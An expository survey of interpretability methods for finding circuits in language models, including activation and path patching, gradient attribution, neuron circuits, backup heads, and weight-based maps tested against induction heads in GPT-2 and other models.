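Neuroscientists distinguish structural from functional connectivity partly because they measure the two with different instruments. In people, diffusion MRI roughly maps the fibre tracts between brain regions, while functional MRI shows which regions' activity rises and falls together. Detailed wiring diagrams require invasive methods. According to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, the worm *C. elegans* was until recently the only adult organism with a complete wiring diagram.

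Even a complete wiring diagram predicted the worm's activity poorly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They compared the responses with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but across all pairs, the simulation predicted the size of the response less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach neurons they aren't directly connected to.

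A wiring diagram can be more useful when combined with knowledge of what the circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network from the wiring of a fly's visual system and set its unknown properties by training it to detect motion. Its neurons' responses agreed well with earlier measurements from real flies.

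In an artificial network, researchers know every weight and nonlinearity, and no signal travels outside the network's components, so they can calculate every activation on a given text exactly. The weights and the text therefore determine everything in an activity map. The map is useful because it summarises which of the many possible connections are likely to matter on that text. For example, it can show that two neurons with a large virtual weight between them are never active together.

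However, a connection can be in use even when its two neurons correlate only weakly. If neuron A is active exactly when neuron B would otherwise respond, and suppresses B, then B stays near zero and the two barely correlate. Only intervening on A would show that the connection is in use. Activity maps are therefore most useful alongside structural maps, for choosing which strongly wired pairs to ablate first.

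## How activation patching and circuit analysis find connections

Researchers can use maps of weights or joint activity to choose which connections to test, but they also need an outcome to measure. In circuit analysis, that outcome is the behaviour they have chosen to explain.

### Choosing a behaviour and pairing the prompts

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task as a set of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose all three for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, now the most common test case in the field. Their prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

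The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

Each prompt also needs a second version without the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones and kept the rest of the sentence, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so there is no longer a single obvious answer.

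Activation patching then takes three runs. The first two process the original prompt $x$ and its partner $x'$, and the researcher saves the activations. The third processes $x$ again, but with the activation $a_c$ of one component $c$ overwritten by its value from $x'$. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. If $D$ is the logit difference, the component's effect is

$$D(x) - D\bigl(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\bigr)$$

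One can also patch in the opposite direction, by starting from $x'$ and restoring one activation from $x$. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the first direction as a measure of necessity and the second as a measure of sufficiency. The two can give opposite results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, overwriting just one has no effect, but restoring just one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour requires both heads, overwriting either one destroys it, and restoring just one does nothing.

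### Following single paths back from the output

Patching a whole head affects every component that reads from it, so this method can't isolate a particular connection. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do that. To test the path from head $h$ to a later component $R$, they gave $R$ the input it would have received if $h$ had processed the partner prompt while the other heads kept their original outputs. They then recomputed everything after $R$. A large drop in the logit difference means the path carries information needed for the task. "Direct" paths in this experiment could still pass through MLPs, but not through other heads.

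They began with paths from each head directly to the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect. These "name mover" heads attend mainly to the correct name and copy it. Two other heads had a large negative effect because they make the model less likely to predict whichever name they attend to.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Patching the paths into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that make them attend less to the repeated name. Patching the paths into the values of those four heads then identified earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The earlier groups detect the repeated name and pass on its position, the middle group reduces attention to it, and the name movers copy the other name.

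When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with their averages on the partner prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. The circuit suggests that the model relies on detecting repetition, so they correctly predicted that repeating the correct name would confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. Still, the main advantage of starting with a behaviour is that it produces a causal claim about a known output, which other people can test on new prompts.

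However, this circuit, the most studied in a language model, contains no neurons because the researchers did not intervene on MLPs while searching for it. In preliminary tests, they could remove any one MLP except the first and the model still did the task well, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. Some neurons outside the circuit therefore matter for this task.

### Scoring all connections with gradients

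GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so patching each one is easy. But it has 623 million neuron pairs. At one run per neuron pair and a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take a week for one prompt pair and about two years for a hundred.

Gradients make the calculation affordable. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope of $D$ with respect to every neuron's input at once. Suppose neuron $m$ outputs $z_m$, and a later neuron $n$ at the same token position has input $a_n$. Patching the direct path between them changes $a_n$ by the change in $z_m$ times the virtual weight. Multiplying this by the slope at $n$ estimates the change in $D$:

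$$\Delta D \approx \bigl(z_m(x') - z_m(x)\bigr)\;\frac{\tilde r_n \cdot w_m}{\sigma(x)}\;\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_n}$$

The first factor is the change in neuron $m$'s output from the original prompt to its partner, the second is the virtual weight with the normalisation factor held fixed, and the third is how much the model's output depends on neuron $n$. Suppose neuron $m$ outputs 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on its partner, the second factor is 0.4, and raising $a_n$ by 1 would raise the logit difference by 0.3. The estimated effect is $-1.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = -0.18$. A structural map contains only the second factor, the virtual weight.

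Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything in the formula except the virtual weights, which take seconds to compute. Each pair then needs only a few multiplications. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number of passes for edge attribution patching, which applies this idea to connections between heads and whole MLPs. Paths through a head need extra calculation, as they do on a structural map.

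The estimate assumes that $D$ responds linearly, which it often doesn't. Suppose neuron $n$ outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If its input is −1, a patch that raises the input to 2 would activate the neuron, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. If the input starts at 0.5 and the patch lowers it by 3, the estimate is six times too large, because the neuron's output can only fall by 0.5. The method also scores each connection while holding everything else at its original value, so it misses effects that appear only when several components change together.

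Researchers can reduce the first error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients. They can also use gradients only to shortlist components, then measure each one's effect exactly by patching it.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on whether neurons are suitable units for circuit analysis. Integrated gradients and a newer alternative are central to its method. Many researchers had assumed that neurons would give large, messy circuits and switched to features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper compares neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and reports supporting evidence from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

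The task was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". The measure was again a logit difference. For each kind of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the units and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuits.

They kept the highest-ranked units and set the rest to their average activations. If $D(C)$ is the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, $D(M)$ the value for the whole model, and $D(\varnothing)$ the value with every unit averaged, then

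$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit's units and leaving the others intact. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the same fraction should fall to 0.

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden units instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, while the output coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits of the same quality.

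A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by a slope calculated in a simplified, nearly linear copy of the model. The copy fixes each attention pattern and normalisation factor at its value on the current prompt. It also fixes the number between 0 and 1 by which SiLU, the gate function, multiplies its input.

RelP also halves the slope through each product inside a gated neuron. Suppose the gate gives 3 and the linear input gives 4, so their product is 12. Multiplying each input by its slope credits each with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the slopes credits each with 6, so the total matches the product. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

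With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both tests, making neuron circuits about as small as those made of SAE features. These neurons are enough to do the MLPs' part of this task, but they are not a complete mechanism, because the attention heads weren't among the units being removed.

The connections were much less sparse. The researchers scored only connections among the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 candidates per example. The best method needed roughly 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. A task can therefore depend on a few neurons with many connections among them. The best method counted only direct effects and left out routes through other neurons, which is somewhat encouraging for maps of direct connections.

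In a second task, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Increasing, reducing or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

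These results are a good reason to try neurons before training a separate set of features, which can introduce its own errors. They don't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron with five roles can look simple on a task that uses one of them. The researchers also selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the strength of the intervention separately for each group. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

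### How the prompts and the test affect the circuit

A neuron with the same output on both prompts scores zero in the formula above, however much the model relies on it. In the indirect-object task, a component that makes the model predict a name would behave much the same with either set of names. It could be essential for completing the sentence but have no effect on the choice between Mary and John, so the search would miss it.

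Replacing activations with zero instead of a partner's values can cause the opposite problem. In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needed, not information about a particular capital.

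The circuit can even change with choices that should be irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the indirect-object prompts, edge attribution patching selected different connections. They also tested ACDC, a method that tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. When they changed the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits averaged 353 connections but had only 174 in common.

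The choice of measure also affects how much the circuits vary between runs. Chen and colleagues ran a third method, which learns which connections to keep, from several random starting points. The two least similar circuits shared 34% of their combined connections when the method had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and 6% when it only had to choose the right name.

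*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the prompts, measure, replacement values and other settings. The resulting circuits differed less than random sets of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they aren't arbitrary. But a researcher who reports one circuit has probably tested only one combination of these settings.

Searching for one behaviour also misses a component's other functions. Two of the heads in the indirect-object circuit are induction heads, but in this task they help signal where the repeated name first appeared. Studying only this task would not have revealed their better-known role, continuing repeated patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much removing a circuit harms the task of interest, then subtract the average harm to other tasks, such as addition and subject–verb agreement. This penalises general-purpose components, but only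 if they affect at least one of the other tasks tested.

### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated for much of the loss. Removing the name movers therefore understates their importance, and the importance of these backups is hard to see while the name movers are working. In one test by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ordinary patching gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When various downstream components were held at their original values so that they could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

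The preprint by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, finds backups by ablating each head twice, once in the normal model and once with the name movers already removed. A backup is a head whose effect grows between the two tests. If $S$ is the set of removed heads and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output, the score for head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

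This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Ablating heads one at a time in the normal model scored 60%, and gradient methods scored 58% to 67%. The 94% figure depended on removing the right heads first, and it fell to about 40% with other sets of three heads that caused similar damage. The method therefore helps to complete a partly known circuit, but can't find one from scratch.

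The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Another preprint, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argues that these components are counterweights that operate all the time. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal from these core neurons in steps, and measured how much certain later components contributed to the answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

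$$E(\lambda) = \text{baseline} + \gamma \lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $\lambda = -1$ reverses it. Most of the later components had a negative $\gamma$. They counteract the core neurons in the normal model, and do so less as the core signal weakens, which looks like a repair. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit followed the same pattern.

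If this account is right, much of the apparent self-repair comes from ordinary connections, and a structural map should contain some of them. The magnitude of $\gamma$ tended to be larger when the core neuron's write vector aligned well with the later component's reading weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment was about as closely related to a component's effect in the normal model, so it doesn't specifically indicate a counterweight. The alignment measure is also unsigned, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that passes the signal on.

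### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without backups, a search can find very different circuits for the same task. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time when they ran with all other connections set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model, but shared only 96. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

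Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If each connection adds a roughly independent amount to the logit difference, a circuit's result is the sum of those amounts. There are vastly more subsets of 32,500 connections than noticeably different sums, so many subsets must give almost the same result. Choosing the correct name also depends only on the sign of the logit difference, so circuits with different sums can make the same choice.

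Their conclusion that the circuits are alternative mechanisms already active in the normal model is less certain. Deleting the first circuit leaves over 90% of the second one's connections in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task. But the 96 connections the circuits share could be critical, and the search rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the test is inconclusive.

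Their smallest circuit is a clearer warning. It has three connections: from the token codes to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 87% of the time. But the head appears to be one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the scores of names. With no input to its queries or keys, it would attend equally to every position. John appears twice, so the head would lower John's score about twice as much as Mary's, leaving Mary ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from how often each name appears, unlike the normal model, in which this head lowers the correct name's score.

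Yavuz found alternatives in a setting closer to the normal model by changing only a few neurons. The questions required two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) to the final answer (Scar). Changing random neurons never had this effect.

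Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The claim that "these 12 neurons" produce an answer may therefore describe an experiment accurately but still be a misleading explanation, because four of them, or a different four, might have had the same effect.

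Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score doesn't always select the one that generalises best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found cases where the more faithful circuit reproduced the behaviour less well on new prompts.

### Choosing between the three approaches

For neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, the three ways of finding connections compare as follows:

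| | Structural map | Activity map | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | Weights | Model and a body of text | Model, paired prompts and an output measure |
| Question answered | Could A directly influence B? | Do A and B vary together on this text? | Does the path from A to B affect this output on these prompts? |
| Cost | About 15 seconds | One pass over the text, plus a correlation for each pair | $6.2 \times 10^8$ runs per pair of prompts, or about three passes with gradients |
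| Typical false positives | Strong weights between neurons that are never active together | Unconnected neurons that share an input | Damage from unnatural replacement values, such as zero |
| Typical false negatives | Influence through heads or other neurons | Connections that keep the later neuron inactive | Backups, and signals that are the same in both prompts |

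## Testing structural maps against known circuits

Researchers can check a structural map against circuits they have already traced by patching. They can see whether a known circuit stands out in a map drawn from the weights alone, and then whether ablating the components that the map groups together harms the expected behaviour. A map with enough lines will include almost every known connection, so the known ones have to rank above most others. As in Xu's tests of head groups, ablating a group also has to do more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers.

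### How induction heads copy

Wang's main test case is induction, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction makes the model more likely to predict "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two steps. First, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the stream at "sat" contains the information that the preceding token was "cat". Then, at the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer attends to "sat", because the token before it matches the current one, and raises the logit for "sat".

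This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so researchers can test it on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that behaves this way on a repeated random sequence. If the two-step mechanism is right, the previous-token head should also write in directions that the induction heads read through their keys. Researchers can use a structural map to test this in the weights.

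To measure copying, Wang gives the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of the block. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The induction gain is the difference between the average losses:

$$G = \bar\ell_{\text{first}} - \bar\ell_{\text{second}}$$

In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. An ablation that raised the loss on the second block to 6.41 and left the first unchanged would halve the gain.

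### Splitting a head into channels

The earlier test of this kind used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the circuit's connections in the weights, but found the ordinary composition score too noisy to help. Pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

A head can write through 64 channels, and a connection may use only one or two of them. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's copying matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simpler parts:

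$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Part $i$ reads along the direction $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. The write directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the read directions. Each part can then have its own composition score with a later head.

The whole-head score can hide an exact match between two directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an earlier head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and a later head reads equally strongly from 64. One write direction matches one read direction exactly, and the rest are randomly oriented. The matching part alone scores 0.125, well above the chance level of 0.036, but the whole head scores only 0.039 because the other 63 parts dilute the match. That would still be about eight standard deviations above chance for heads with such evenly spread weights, but it wouldn't stand out in a trained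 model. Among the connections into keys that Wang counts as above chance in GPT-2 small, the median is 16 standard deviations.

Merullo and colleagues found this kind of concentration in the four inhibition heads, which make a name mover attend less to the repeated name. In one of these heads, a single part's score with the name mover was five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. An earlier head that detects repeated tokens connected to the inhibition heads through two parts.

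They then removed individual parts and measured how much more attention the name mover paid to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing an inhibition head's top-scoring part usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. In a more revealing test, they kept only one part of each head. The difference was about 0.7 in the normal model, 0.3 when they kept the parts that composed most strongly with the name mover, and 0.04 when they kept each head's largest part. The composition score had therefore identified the useful parts, which were not simply the largest ones.

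The researchers also started from one part of an inhibition head in layer 7 and searched for the heads that wrote to it or read from it. Many heads from the indirect-object circuit stood out, much more clearly than they had with whole-head scores. This is good evidence that the weights contain the circuit, but the researchers took their starting point from the known circuit and judged by eye which heads stood out.

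Splitting heads didn't help with induction, because no part of the previous-token head stood out in its connection to the keys of an induction head. This may be because the signal has to identify one of 50,257 tokens, which probably requires many directions, while a signal like "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name" can fit in one. A whole-head score is better suited to a signal spread across many directions.

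### A community that contains the induction heads

Wang used whole-head scores to draw a graph of GPT-2 small's attention heads. After the comparison with similar pairs, the graph has 1,051 selected connections between 717 pairs of heads, because some pairs are connected by more than one route. These connections join 133 heads into a single network, and the other 11 heads have none.

Wang then divided the network into communities using the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division with high modularity:

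$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the total link weights of the heads in that community. Each link's weight is the number of selected routes, from one to three. Modularity is the share of link weight inside communities, minus the share expected if links were placed at random while each head kept its total link weight.

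The algorithm divided the heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19, with a modularity of 0.283. That score isn't strong evidence of real communities, because the algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity and finds some even in random graphs. A standard approximation that ignores link weights gives about 0.28 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links. The division was fairly stable when Wang reran the algorithm with ten different random seeds, but this doesn't show that any of the communities has a function.

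The known circuits provide better evidence. The 30-head community contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads from their behaviour. These five heads stayed together in all ten runs, along with two of the three main name movers. If we assigned the 133 heads at random to communities of these sizes, all five induction heads would end up together about once in 440 tries. However, the induction heads aren't independent, since the same earlier heads may feed several of them.

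The map also shows the correct source of the induction heads' input. Each of the five induction heads has between 60 and 84 heads in earlier layers, and in every case the one most strongly coupled into its keys is the known previous-token head in layer 4. This is a more specific success than finding the community, because it identifies a particular connection that the mechanism requires.

For the ablation test, Wang replaced the signal from each chosen head with its average and compared the damage with that from five random sets, matched by size and layer:

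| Ablated heads in GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing the whole community nearly eliminates copying and raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so the damage extends beyond copying. Removing the previous-token head alone has almost no effect, and removing the other 24 heads does less damage than removing one of their random control sets, which destroys 36.1% of the gain. But removing all 25 destroys 72.9%. Several heads can probably supply the previous-token signal, so copying continues until most of them are removed.

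The community therefore contains important heads that weren't among the five. But choosing five was arbitrary, and a longer list based on behaviour might have done just as well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after the outputs of every identified induction head were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. It would be fairer to compare Wang's community with the 30 heads that have the strongest induction or previous-token behaviour.

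Wang repeated the ablation in five other models, with mixed results. In the table, the layer-matched controls have the same number of heads per layer as the community, and the size-matched controls use only heads from outside the community. The GPT-2 small control result differs slightly from the one above because Wang drew new random sets.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched controls | Size-matched controls |
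|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result. Removing only its five induction heads has little effect, but removing the whole community, about an eighth of the model's heads, destroys almost all copying. The GPT-Neo result does not really support the map, because removing random sets of heads from the same layers does nearly as much damage. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat and suggests that its unusual residual stream makes it fragile. In GPT-2 large, the figure exceeds 100% because ablation makes the repeated block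 harder to predict than the first. It also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 43% of all heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so Wang's layer-matched controls had to reuse 222 of the community's heads. Removing those controls destroyed 90.5% of the gain. The size-matched controls removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, yet copying barely changed. The community therefore seems to contain nearly everything that copying needs, but it's too large to narrow down which heads copying depends on.

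Wang also used the map to predict which directions in the stream are needed for copying. Of the ten directions that attention heads, embeddings and unembedding share most, Wang chose the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions typically destroyed 3% or less. Deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. A rise of 8 makes the correct token about 3,000 times less likely on average, so the deletion damaged much more than copying in the Pythia models.

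### The neurons that feed the induction heads

Only one of Wang's ablations tests the part of the map that includes neurons. For each neuron $m$ in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, Wang added up its squared couplings to the model's five induction heads, through their keys, queries and values:

$$s_m = \sum_{h}\left[C_K(m,h)^2 + C_Q(m,h)^2 + C_V(m,h)^2\right]$$

Wang then replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with their averages. For comparison, five random sets had the same number of neurons in each layer:

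| Neurons ablated | GPT-2 small | Median control | Pythia-160m | Median control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The top 100 neurons have almost no effect on copying. The result for the top 300 is unconvincing in Pythia-160m, because one random set of that size destroyed 17.9% of the gain. The top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of each model's total, have a clearly larger effect than random sets of the same size, the most damaging of which destroyed only 0.9% of the gain in GPT-2 small and 9.2% in Pythia-160m.

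GPT-2 small provides better evidence than Pythia-160m because removing the top 1,000 neurons does less damage to its performance on ordinary text. When Wang removes them, GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text rises by 0.11, compared with 0.05 for random sets. Pythia-160m's loss rises by 1.42, compared with 0.09 for random sets. Some of the damage to copying in Pythia-160m may therefore come from removing neurons that the whole model relies on, whether or not they help the induction heads.

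Even in GPT-2 small, the test measures the effect of whole neurons, not individual connections. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes its signal from every component that reads it, including other neurons and the unembedding. The damage could therefore come from paths that bypass the induction heads. A useful control would be to repeat the test on equally active neurons from the same layers that couple strongly to other heads. If this harmed copying just as much, coupling to the induction heads would explain little of the damage.

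Induction is also a poor test of a neuron map, because attention heads perform most of the computation and can perform induction without any neurons. In GPT-2 small, four of the five induction heads each rank among the three heads in their layer most weakly coupled to their top neuron writers. A perfect map of neuron connections might therefore contain very little information about copying. Wang suggests testing a capability that depends more on MLPs, such as recalling facts.

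A fair test could begin with a behaviour for which patching has already identified important neurons and connections. Arora and colleagues' subject–verb agreement task would be a good candidate, although their models have gated neurons, so the map would have to score both read vectors. Researchers could fix the map's cutoff in advance and check whether it ranks the important connections above other pairs from the same layers with similar activity. They could then ablate a single connection by changing only the later neuron's input:

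$$a_n \;\rightarrow\; a_n - (z_m - \bar z_m)\,\frac{\tilde r_n \cdot w_m}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $z_m$ is neuron $m$'s output and $\bar z_m$ is its average. Every other component would still receive neuron $m$'s normal output, so any change in behaviour would come from this connection.

### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

Researchers had already tried grouping neurons by their weights in simpler networks. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image classifiers as graphs, with the absolute weights between neurons in adjacent layers as links. They looked for clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with a low normalised cut:

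$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of links leaving cluster $X_i$, and the denominator is the sum of its neurons' link weights. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that leads outside it. To test whether the clusters reflected more than the sizes of the weights, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again.

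In one experiment, researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights, and divided each network into ten clusters. All ten networks had a lower n-cut (less link weight between clusters) than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. But about 71% of a cluster's link weight went to neurons outside it, compared with 74% after shuffling. With dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, the share fell to 67%. The clusters are unlikely to be accidental, but they are far from separate modules. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), similarly describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

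The pattern also varied between networks. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, were reliably more clustered than their shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually weren't, unless the researchers combined dropout with removing weights. In the 2020 study, five of ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

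Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network work on separate problems. They trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images had the same label. In the other, the images were unrelated and the network had to add their labels. The second task favours processing each image separately, and it produced networks that were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions.

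However, neurons in a cluster may not share a function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a test for this, which generates an image that excites the whole cluster as much as possible. If one image strongly excites all the neurons, they probably respond to related things. The test could also be useful for clusters of transformer neurons, with text in place of images. Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and Wang's communities contain only attention heads.

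### Confirming circuits and discovering them

Structural maps have confirmed parts of known circuits between attention heads, but there is much less evidence that they can discover new circuits. Wang's community contains heads missing from the list of five induction heads, and removing these additional heads harms copying. But Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads, and didn't trace what each additional head does.

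Merullo and colleagues came closer to discovering a new connection. They searched for other heads with parts that strongly matched the name mover's attention weights, and found four that earlier work on the circuit hadn't linked to it. The strongest match, a head in layer 8, seems to attend to plausible next words. After a phrase like "I am eating", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that fitted the verb, such as "pork", compared with about 5% for a noun that didn't.

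The causal evidence was weaker. The researchers changed the residual stream along the direction this head writes to, expecting the name mover to attend more to the same word. Its attention rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied considerably between examples. The connection inferred from the weights is promising, but the experiment didn't establish what it does.

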